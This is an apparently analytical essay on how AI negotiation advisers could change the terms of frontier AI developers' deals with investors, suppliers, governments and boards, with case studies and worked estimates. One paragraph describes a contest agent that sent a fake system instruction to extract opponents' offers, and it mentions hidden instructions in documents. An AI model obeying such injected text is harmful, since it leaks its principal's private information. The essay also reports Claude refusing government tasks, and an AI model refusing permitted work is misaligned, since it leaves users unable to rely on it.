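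Few people discount as much as they should in theory. In the original experiment, more than 90% of participants made an offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. Offers were somewhat lower when real money was at stake. Thaler also describes a test in which 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw their profit or loss after each one. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less. *Evaluation of Learning in the Bilateral Winner's Curse* (Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, 1988) attributes such losses to people ignoring how the other side's behavior depends on the circumstances.

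Professionals are not obviously safer. In a related experiment with sealed bids for contracts, managers of construction firms did no better than students. The researchers suspected that the managers avoid overconfident bids at work by following rules of thumb that they couldn't apply in the laboratory. Investors and officials may well have such rules for sellers who know the business better than they do, but they are less likely to have one for a seller whose private software estimates the value of things neither side knows about directly.

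### How much to spend on defence

A counterparty that can't detect an adviser can still work out what protection is worth. Let S be the surplus, p the chance that the other side has a hidden adviser, L the share the counterparty would lose to it, and e the fraction of that loss a defence would prevent. The defence is worth buying if it costs less than

p × L × S × e

With a surplus of $200m, a 30% chance of an adviser and a loss of 10.3 points, the expected loss is 0.30 × 0.103 × $200m, or about $6.2m. A defence that prevents half of that loss is worth up to $3.1m.

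The 10.3 points are GPT-5's lead over an even split in PieArena's price case, where it typed its own messages, so they probably overstate what it would win by advising a person, who may not follow its advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use an AI's advice, with 243 people who played Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser, one with an AI coach that commented on their own proposals, and one in which they could let the AI play for them. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own, but people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them. The groups' total gains rose significantly only when people could hand over control. All three players had the same AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a player with an adviser would gain at the expense of someone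 without one.

The 30% is only an illustration, and it is too low for a frontier developer, which has the best models and may well use them to negotiate. The table shows the expected loss under different assumptions. Three points represents a counterparty that already uses a good public model.

| Chance of a hidden adviser | Loss of 10.3 points | Loss of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6.2m | $1.8m |
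| 90% | $18.5m | $5.4m |

Under the formula, detecting an adviser helps only when the defence is expensive. A $100,000 defence that works reasonably well is worth having in every case in the table, so there is no need to find out whether the adviser exists. A $10m defence that prevents the entire $20.6m loss is worth having only if the chance of an adviser is above 49%, and evidence from a single earlier deal would rarely raise an estimate of 30% to that level.

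The cost of a defence includes any deals it prevents. If the counterparty would get $100m from an even split, a defence that raises the risk of a breakdown by more than about six percentage points costs it more, on average, than a 30% chance of facing a hidden adviser.

### The defences

Rival bidders protect a counterparty however clever the other side's adviser is. In the earlier example of a division with a bargaining range of $800m–$1,000m, a developer whose adviser wins it 60.3% of the surplus would buy the division for $879.4m. If another buyer has made a firm offer of $900m, the developer has to match it. Seeking rival bids takes the owner time and management attention, and means showing confidential figures to more companies.

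However, rival bidders protect the seller less when the developer is better than they are at valuing the division. Povel and Singh (2006) explain that in company sales, less informed bidders hold back because they have more reason to fear overpaying. They argue that the seller can get the highest price by first offering the better-informed bidder an exclusive deal and turning to the other only if that bidder refuses.

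Standard terms, such as a published price or an industry's usual contract, leave an adviser less to influence. They take little effort to use but can prevent valuable trades. In the earlier example, each side gained $20m by agreeing to a later closing date. A seller who refused to discuss the date for fear of an AI would lose that $20m while trying to protect the $6.2m. Standard terms are best kept for issues on which neither side has unusual needs.

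An independent valuation stops a skilled negotiator from shifting the counterparty's estimate of the deal's value, and it narrows the range of hidden values that causes trouble in the company-purchase problem. The fee should be small next to a surplus of $200m. But an outside valuer sees only what the other side discloses, and may have less information about a developer's next model than the developer's own software has.

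Warranties deal with what the valuer can't see. The seller promises that certain facts are true and pays compensation if they aren't, which makes hiding bad news expensive. If the developer is the better-informed buyer, it may be hiding good news, so the seller can ask for a share of later profits instead. Both arrangements can lead to years of argument over what happened and who caused it, and neither protects against an adviser that is just good at haggling over the price.

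Delay gives a counterparty time to check a complicated offer before answering. If the $200m surplus shrinks by 10% a year, two weeks cost about $0.8m, or $0.4m for each side. That is reasonable for a large company, but not for a start-up running out of cash. Delay also gives the other side's negotiator time to consult the AI again. If the main worry is live advice, long meetings in person without screens are a better defence, though they also take away the counterparty's own tools. Program on Negotiation's *What is the Winner's Curse?* recommends meeting face to face for a different reason: the less informed side can learn a lot from the conversation.

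Using one's own public AI is probably the best value, since it costs little and closes much of the gap. The National Law Review suggests that people who know the other side is using AI might first run their messages through one themselves to anticipate the response. It also advises giving reasons for a position, because the other side's AI can take them into account.

The new risk is that the AI reveals private information. According to MIT Sloan, one agent in MIT's negotiation contest sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked them to list their offers from opening to "best and final" and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answer. An adviser whose messages only its owner can read is harder to exploit this way, but a document from the other side could still contain hidden instructions that distort its advice.

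A general duty to disclose AI use would reveal little in talks between large companies, since most of them now use AI somewhere and would nearly always answer yes. Parts of the legal world are moving towards such a duty. Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* (2026) describes three emerging approaches to disclosure by mediators and arbitrators, and UMass (2026) reports on guidance that advises people who work in dispute resolution to say clearly when they use AI. Two companies could write a similar duty into the ground rules for their talks, but to be useful it would have to cover whether the model is available to the public and what private data it has seen. The other side would have no easy way to check the answers.

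People who disclose AI help can also lose trust by doing so. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less if a label said they had used an AI writing assistant, although humans had written every profile. In the LinkedIn study itself, AI changes to the posts made no significant difference to trust on average. If the label rather than the text lowers trust, a negotiator does better by not disclosing an AI adviser. If Bahmani's result for women is real, disclosure could also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect.

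### Reputation in repeated dealings

A developer that meets the same investors, suppliers and officials year after year has more to lose from suspicion than a company making a single sale. An advantage of three percentage points on a $200m surplus is worth $6m. A counterparty that refuses to deal costs the developer its whole $106m share, so one refusal in every 18 deals would cancel the gain.

Counterparties can also learn more together than separately. No investor is likely to do 19 large deals with the same developer, but a law firm or investment bank might negotiate against it that often. The firm or bank would know its own clients' limits and could notice that the developer keeps finding them. Confidentiality rules would restrict what it could tell anyone, but it could still advise the next client to bring better help.

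Suspicion of AI help can also make goodwill less convincing. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people learn less about a sender's character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. An apology after a difficult round may do little for the relationship if the other side thinks a model drafted it.

Reputation is a weaker limit on a frontier developer than on most companies, however, because people will suspect it of using AI whatever it does. If counterparties discount its offers either way, the developer would lose the adviser's help by giving it up and still face the discount. It would do better to reduce the reasons for suspicion. It could offer warranties, pay for a valuer chosen by the other side, or give the other side access to the same model during the talks. Sharing the model would remove most of the developer's bargaining advantage,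 but could be worthwhile in a deal that would otherwise fail because the buyer fears what the seller knows.

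## Estimating the gain in deals with investors and commercial partners

A frontier AI developer's largest commercial deals are with the investors who fund it and the companies that supply its computing power. No published experiment has tested an AI negotiator in a deal of that kind, so any estimate has to combine the facts of the deal with results from experiments on much smaller ones.

### The procedure

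1. Work out what each side would do if the talks failed, and what that would be worth to it.
2. Turn those alternatives into reservation prices, and put a money value, S, on the surplus between them.
3. Choose a plausible change in the holder's share of the surplus, Δ. Against a counterparty with a good public model, three percentage points is a reasonable middle guess. Against one with no AI, GPT-5's lead of 10.3 points over business students is a generous figure.
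4. Estimate the fraction of that change, e, that the counterparty's defences would prevent, such as rival bidders or an independent valuation.
5. Value the control terms separately, because a change in share says nothing about who gets a veto.

The first four steps give

gain = Δ × S × (1 − e)

If the surplus is $200m, an extra three percentage points of it is worth $6m to the holder, or $3m if defences prevent half of the gain. The surplus is usually the least reliable number because it depends on a guess at the other side's reservation price. If that guess makes the surplus five times too large, the estimated gain will be too.

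### A funding round

Suppose a company wants to raise $10bn. It negotiates with investors over the pre-money valuation, which is what they agree the company is worth before the new money arrives. The investors' stake is their money divided by the sum of the valuation and their money, so a valuation of $200bn gives them 10/210, or 4.76%.

The table compares a round in which both sides would accept anything from $190bn to $210bn with one in which they would accept anything from $100bn to $300bn. The last column shows the value of the shares that the existing owners keep, assuming the company is worth $210bn after the round.

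| Acceptable valuations | Company's share of the range | Agreed valuation | Investors' stake | Gain for existing owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $190bn–$210bn | 50% | $200.0bn | 4.76% | none |
| $190bn–$210bn | 53% | $200.6bn | 4.75% | $28m |
| $190bn–$210bn | 60.3% | $202.1bn | 4.72% | $97m |
| $100bn–$300bn | 50% | $200.0bn | 4.76% | none |
| $100bn–$300bn | 53% | $206.0bn | 4.63% | $278m |
| $100bn–$300bn | 60.3% | $220.6bn | 4.34% | $893m |

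The 60.3% comes from PieArena's experiment with students, and nobody knows whether GPT-5 or any newer model would do as well against a professional investor.

The gains are small relative to the valuations because the company is selling only about a twentieth of itself. Investors get 5.00% of the company at a $190bn valuation and 4.55% at $210bn. That difference is worth about $950m, so the surplus to bargain over is much smaller than the $20bn range of valuations.

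When the range is wide, the result also depends on whether the two sides think they are splitting the valuation or the stake. The stakes at the two ends of the wider range are 9.09% and 3.23%. Their midpoint is 6.16%, well above the 4.76% that comes from splitting the valuation evenly. Nash's rule gives 6.16%, since each side's gain changes in proportion to the stake. Winning 60.3% of the range of stakes would lower the stake to 5.55%, which saves the owners about $1.3bn instead of $893m. Getting the investors to discuss valuations from the start would gain the owners more than that, because an even split would then give up 4.76% rather than 6.16%.

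A second investor would often help more than a better negotiator. If a rival makes a firm offer at $280bn in the wider case, the first investor has to match it and gets a stake of 3.45% or less. That is three times the improvement from GPT-5's 60.3%. The range also shrinks to between $280bn and $300bn, so a better negotiator could add little. A developer with several investors competing for its shares is probably closer to the narrow case, even when its value is uncertain.

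The company can also lose by pushing too hard. In the narrow case, an even split leaves it $500m better off than no deal. If defences cut the $97m gain to $49m, a tougher style that stops one round in eleven from closing would cancel the remaining gain.

The timing of payments also affects the value of a deal. According to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), the Japanese investment group agreed in February 2026 to put $30bn into OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $730bn. It planned to pay $10bn in each of April, July and October, all at the same valuation. At an interest rate of 9% a year, delaying the second and third payments is worth about $675m to SoftBank, or 2.25% of its investment, which an adviser who looked only at the valuation would have missed. OpenAI may not have needed all the money in April, so this could have been a sensible trade.

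A small difference in price can end up being worth much more if the company grows. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Amazon's early loans to Anthropic convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the lower conversion price had been 10% higher, Amazon would have received shares worth $3.6bn less at the IPO price for every $1bn it converted. When the two companies signed, that would have looked like a difference of about $91m.

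### What human advisers add

Companies already pay investment banks and law firms to improve such deals, so a private model would be used alongside these professionals. *Do Investment Banks Matter for M&A Returns?* (Bao and Edmans, 2011) compared how the stock market reacted to takeovers when different banks advised the buyer. The average buyer's shares rose 0.72%. The gap between banks at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 1.26 percentage points, which is $630m for a buyer worth $50bn.

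In *When It Pays to Pay Your Investment Banker*, Golubov, Petmezas and Travlos (2012) estimate that using a top-tier bank benefits an average buyer by about $66m. They found this benefit only when the target was a listed company, and attribute it partly to better matches between buyer and target and partly to buyers getting a larger share of the gains.

Neither study isolates bargaining skill, since a bank can also help by talking its client out of a bad purchase. Earlier research had found no positive link between a bank's standing and its clients' results, and taking over a listed company is different from raising money. Still, these results make it plausible that better advice can change the terms even when both sides have professionals. They are also a reason to use three points rather than 10.3 in the calculation above, because the developer's counterparties will have good advisers too.

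### Why control can matter more than price

After a deal, control terms decide who votes, who appoints directors, who may sell to whom, and who can leave. They are hard to value because most of them matter only in circumstances that may never arise. Suppose the company in the narrow funding round gives its investors a veto over future mergers. If there is a 10% chance that they will block a merger worth $5bn to the other owners, the veto costs those owners an expected $500m, about five times what GPT-5's 60.3% would have saved them on price.

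Anthropic's share structure almost completely separates a share's price from the control it gives. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains that one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If the founders' share carried 49.9% of the votes instead, its price would hardly change, but the other shareholders could outvote them.

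Amazon and Google own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, and the shares they received in the offering carry no votes until sold. Technopolis News also reports that a group of suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26bn of this non-voting stock. These investors evidently valued the shares, or the business that comes with them, enough to accept having no vote. The filing can't show what Anthropic offered in return, or whether anyone asked for votes and didn't get them.

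An AI adviser might be more useful for working out contract terms than for haggling over price. It can read every draft, trace how a definition on one page changes a right on another, and list the situations in which a clause would hurt the side it advises. No experiment has tested whether a private model does this better than a public one, and the other side's lawyers can run a public model on the same draft. A clause that one side doesn't understand may also end up in court, where a judge could reject the other side's clever reading of it.

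### OpenAI and Microsoft

The renegotiation between OpenAI and Microsoft that ended on October 28, 2025 shows how much of a large deal consists of control terms. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and supplied OpenAI's computing power through its Azure cloud service. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company that could raise money more easily, and the two disagreed about how much of that company Microsoft should own.

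Microsoft (2025) described the old terms in a January statement, and OpenAI (2025) published the new ones jointly with Microsoft. In the table, the API is the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Issue | Before | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | 32.5%, leaving out the effect of recent funding rounds | About 27%, worth about $135bn |
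| Cloud purchases | A large commitment to Azure, with Microsoft having first refusal on new capacity | Another $250bn of Azure services, without first refusal |
| Exclusivity | API only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Through 2030, but not covering AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, but an independent panel must confirm it |

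CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the old rule on AGI from OpenAI's website. The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI.

Some or all of the fall in Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27% is ordinary dilution, because the first figure excludes the shares that went to new investors and the second includes them. The statement doesn't give enough detail to work out how much of the fall, if any, was a concession by Microsoft.

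Microsoft had a comfortable alternative to a new deal with OpenAI. *Microsoft prepared to abandon high stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) describes a plan to walk away and rely on the existing contract, which gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. Like the tenant in the earlier example, Microsoft could use this alternative while the talks continued. But it also stood to gain from OpenAI's success, as a shareholder and a supplier. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026.

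In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40bn in OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $260bn. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) states that the second payment would be up to $30bn if OpenAI completed its reorganization by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, and $10bn if it didn't.

Missing the deadline would have cost OpenAI less than the $20bn difference, because it would have kept the shares it was going to give in return. Microsoft's 27% stake, valued at $135bn, implies that OpenAI was worth $500bn by October, far above SoftBank's price. OpenAI might have been able to sell the same shares to someone else for more, though perhaps not if the reorganization had just failed.

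OpenAI could also threaten Microsoft. According to ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives considered making that accusation publicly. The company was already buying computing power elsewhere, including in a $12bn deal with the cloud company CoreWeave. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out that its board could also declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, which might let it leave the contract or at least give it leverage in renegotiating.

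The strength of that last threat depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that a 2023 agreement instead required systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100bn. A board could argue from a forecast that a system had this ability, whereas profits already earned would appear in the accounts. If the report's wording matches the contract, that difference determined whether OpenAI could use the clause within months or had to wait years.

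Each percentage point of OpenAI was worth about $5bn. Nobody outside the talks knows the reservation prices, but suppose both sides would have accepted any stake for Microsoft between 25% and 30%. They would then have had a surplus of $25bn to divide. A bargaining advantage of three points of that surplus would have moved the stake by 0.15 percentage points, worth $750m, and GPT-5's lead of 10.3 points would have been worth about $2.6bn. The price of the cloud services could matter as much, since a 1% discount on $250bn saves $2.5bn.

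The AGI panel could easily have been worth more than either. Even after October 2025, Microsoft's exclusive rights to the API, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods would end if the panel confirmed AGI. Suppose those rights were worth $50bn and adding the panel cut the chance of losing them early from 20% to 10%. The change would then be worth $5bn to Microsoft, as much as a 1% stake in OpenAI. These figures are invented, but both companies must have made a similar estimate, and a company with a model that estimated the chances more accurately would have known what to offer for the change.

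With better advice, the two companies might also have found mutually beneficial trades sooner. The final agreement appears to contain several. OpenAI got its reorganization and more freedom to choose suppliers, while Microsoft got a large order and two more years of access to models. Both sides had experienced negotiators and lawyers, yet the Financial Times was reporting a possible breakdown four months before they signed. Because the talks covered so many issues, they resembled PieArena's hiring case more than its price case, and GPT-5 did no better than students in the hiring case.

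Some of the terms didn't last. In February 2026 Amazon announced plans to invest $50bn in OpenAI alongside a cloud deal. OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the new funding and partners changed nothing in their agreement. The analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) writes that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but didn't go to court. On April 27 the two companies announced that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's license was no longer exclusive.

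According to Microsoft's announcement, the company would in return stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technology's progress. Willison interprets these terms as the end of the AGI clause.

The exclusivity that Microsoft had kept "until AGI" lasted six months. OpenAI's new partner probably did more to end it than any improvement in OpenAI's arguments. An October estimate that assumed the exclusivity would last through 2030 would have valued it far too highly. Terms that depend on the other side's continued cooperation are worth less than their wording suggests, so a negotiator should discount them before trading shares or cash for them.

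### Chips on credit

A clause in a deal can cost more than the headline price, as in Anthropic's agreement with the chip company Broadcom, effective March 31, 2026. Rijo (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can pay up to $42bn of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter.

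After five years, $1bn of notes would grow to $1.56bn at 9% and $1.90bn at 13%. Negotiating the normal rate down from 9% to 8.5% would save Anthropic about $38m, while avoiding the 13% rate would save about $335m. A definition of breach that made a breach 11 percentage points less likely would therefore be worth roughly as much as the half-point cut, and might be easier to get if Broadcom already thought a breach unlikely.

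Google has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, committing $10bn in April and another $30bn that depends on milestones (Fortune, 2026). Rijo reports that Google can tie this money to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. If Anthropic can forecast its own revenue better than Google can, it could accept a target that looks demanding but that it expects to hit, in exchange for something else. Google might guard against this by treating Anthropic's willingness to accept a target as evidence that the target is easy.

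Exit terms can also have hidden monetary value. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic must pay for some of its computing capacity even if that capacity goes unused, but can cancel other contracts. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800bn, compared with $131bn on hand.

Suppose a developer signs a $10bn contract and there is a 20% chance that it will need only half the capacity. It could resell the other half at 60% of what it paid, losing $2bn. A right to cancel that half would save it $400m on average, the same as a 4% discount. By comparison, if the surplus is 10% of the contract's price, winning an extra three percentage points of the surplus is worth $30m.

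The supplier may be able to offer this right cheaply. A large cloud company has many other customers, and if it could resell the unused half at 90% of the original price, the right would cost it $100m on average. Adding the right to the contract would then create $300m of value, or $150m for each side if they split it evenly. To see this trade, the developer needs to forecast its own demand and the supplier needs to forecast the resale market. A supplier that uses a weak model, or none, may refuse the clause even though it would profit from it.

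## Estimating the gain in dealings with governments and boards

If an investor refuses a developer's terms, both sides are left with the alternatives they already had. A government can also make the developer's alternative worse by passing a law, prosecuting, buying from a competitor or declaring the company a security risk, so the developer may lose far more than the deal if talks fail.

A company's directors have a different kind of power, since they can demand information from the executive who is negotiating with them and can dismiss that executive. They owe their duties to the company, or to its mission if it is a nonprofit, and not to the chief executive. Bluffing about a reservation price is normal when bargaining with a supplier, but an executive who misleads the board may be breaching a duty.

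The procedure for investors and partners still works for money terms, but it needs a second part:

gain = Δ × S × (1 − e) + r × C

C is the cost of a punishment such as a ban or a dismissal, and r is how much the adviser reduces the chance of it. When C is large, the second part can easily exceed the first.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) detail how the two sides fell out over those two bans.

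In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, from December 4 to March 4. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

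Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was not walking away, but that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two bans. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

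The Pentagon made two designations under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism of the government, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

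On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Claude had previously refused some tasks from government users, and a dispute over its use in a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

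The wording of the two laws probably contributed to the split. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case covers the same risk from "any person", which is much easier to apply to an American supplier.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

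For now, the two rulings seem to leave Anthropic in roughly the position that MeriTalk, a government technology publication, described after the first court orders in April. The Pentagon can exclude the company, and defense contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies can still buy from it.

### What better bargaining could have changed

The bans mattered far more to Anthropic than the contract. Even if the whole $200m had been surplus, winning three more percentage points of it would have brought only $6m. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $2bn, an adviser who made the bans just one percentage point less likely would have saved $20m in revenue on average. These figures are revenue, not profit, and Anthropic had a reason to estimate high in a lawsuit, but avoiding the bans was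 still clearly worth more.

Bargaining could probably have done little to change the Pentagon's main demand after January 9, because an exception for Anthropic would have meant reversing a public policy. The Pentagon also had a good alternative. Hegseth said many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Replacing Claude would take time, as the six-month phase-out suggests, but Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. In an ordinary sale, the two sides could have parted at that point, but the government's legal power made parting much more damaging for Anthropic.

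There may have been room for a deal on autonomous weapons. Anthropic objected that Claude wasn't reliable enough, and Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve its reliability. One possible compromise was a ban that would lapse once Claude passed a reliability test conducted by the Pentagon, which would have left Anthropic no veto. This suggestion is made with hindsight, and the Pentagon might have rejected any ban. Surveillance was harder to settle because Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law could not address his objection.

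An adviser might also have caught an offer that backfired. At a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but Michael later cited it as evidence that the company wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Someone who read the proposal from a military commander's point of view might have seen the problem, and a language model can do that for little money.

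Michael's memo justifying the designation also raised the fear that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. This was a factual mistake, because the company can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have cleared this up if it had received notice.

But clearing it up might not have been enough. The government later cited a different risk, that Anthropic would tamper with a future version, and Lin concluded from this that even accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have protected the company. At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

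On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Michael was still bargaining after his superiors had acted. Better messages to him might have produced a contract sooner, but he could not have promised that the president would wait for it, which limits what a negotiation adviser could have gained.

Anthropic's main alternative was going to court, which was slow. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation during the case, so the company waited more than five months for a decision and then lost. Its position elsewhere in government improved because it had something the government wanted, which is leverage rather than bargaining skill. In April it announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and senior White House officials were soon discussing how to work together on it.

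The Pentagon's supporters would deny that its decision came from a failure of communication. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical military technology creates real uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. If the dispute was over that control, both sides understood each other well enough, and a better adviser could only have helped Anthropic see earlier that it had to give in or leave.

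### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI's talks with Delaware and California over its 2025 restructuring ended in an agreement, but the states' attorneys general could presumably have gone to court to stop a restructuring they opposed. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise such nonprofits on the public's behalf.

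OpenAI first proposed to remove its nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced a new plan in which the nonprofit would control a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Jennings then spent months on the details, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She called it "a long and intensive negotiation".

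The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fuller version of what OpenAI promised. Several of the main commitments have limits that are easy to miss:

| Commitment | Limit |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the new company's directors | Only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | They may weigh shareholders' interests on everything else, and the memorandum doesn't fully define these issues |
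| A nonprofit safety committee can halt the release of a model | The committee already had this power |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | Only one other nonprofit director has to do the same |
| The company gives the nonprofit research, models and staff time for free | Only what the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission | The memorandum gives California notice, not a veto |

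Some of these promises were probably easy for OpenAI to make. It agreed to keep its headquarters in California, publish annual progress reports and meet state officials regularly. The safety committee's powers mostly continued existing practice, though the states still benefited from making that practice binding. A good adviser looks for such trades, and OpenAI evidently found several with ordinary lawyers.

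The states won their biggest concession before most of this drafting began, when OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. They appear to have won it because of their legal power and because OpenAI needed to finish the restructuring. Part of SoftBank's investment depended on completing it by about the end of 2025, while the attorneys general had no such deadline.

The states were also hard to outmaneuver in private because outside groups were involved. Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations jointly petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and the company had to answer them in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Such groups have time to study a plan that busy officials may skim.

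California also protected itself against being misled. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so an adviser that won better terms by concealing one would have put the whole agreement at risk. When OpenAI later seeks approval for a change that requires notice, the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and the 21 days don't start until the notice is complete.

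### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors controlled the nonprofit, which controlled the business, so they didn't need consent from Microsoft or any other investor. But by late Tuesday of the following week, they had agreed to take Altman back.

The table reconstructs how each side's alternatives changed over the weekend. It is partly inference, because the parties have not published their own calculations.

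| Party | Alternative on Friday | Alternative by Monday night |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Run OpenAI under an interim chief executive | Run a company without most of its staff |
| Altman | Start a new company | Lead a new laboratory at Microsoft |
| Staff | Stay, or look for other jobs one by one | Move to Microsoft together |
| Microsoft | Rely on a partner it didn't control | Hire the team and keep its license to OpenAI's existing technology |

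The staff's threat changed the most. An engineer who resigns alone gives up a good job and barely affects the company. By Monday night, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered every employee a job. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter.

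It isn't clear that the staff would have left. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and employees later told Business Insider that few of them wanted to work at Microsoft. In theory, an outside option that nobody would take shouldn't affect a deal, but the directors couldn't find out whether the threat was real without risking the company. They reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger, which would have given them an alternative of their own, but no merger followed.

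The directors still got Altman to return without a seat on the board and to accept an investigation into the events. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, stayed on and was joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The old board could insist on these terms because only it could reinstate Altman and appoint its own successors. The staff could wreck OpenAI by leaving, but they had no vote on either decision. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months after his return, when a law firm had concluded that his conduct had not required his dismissal.

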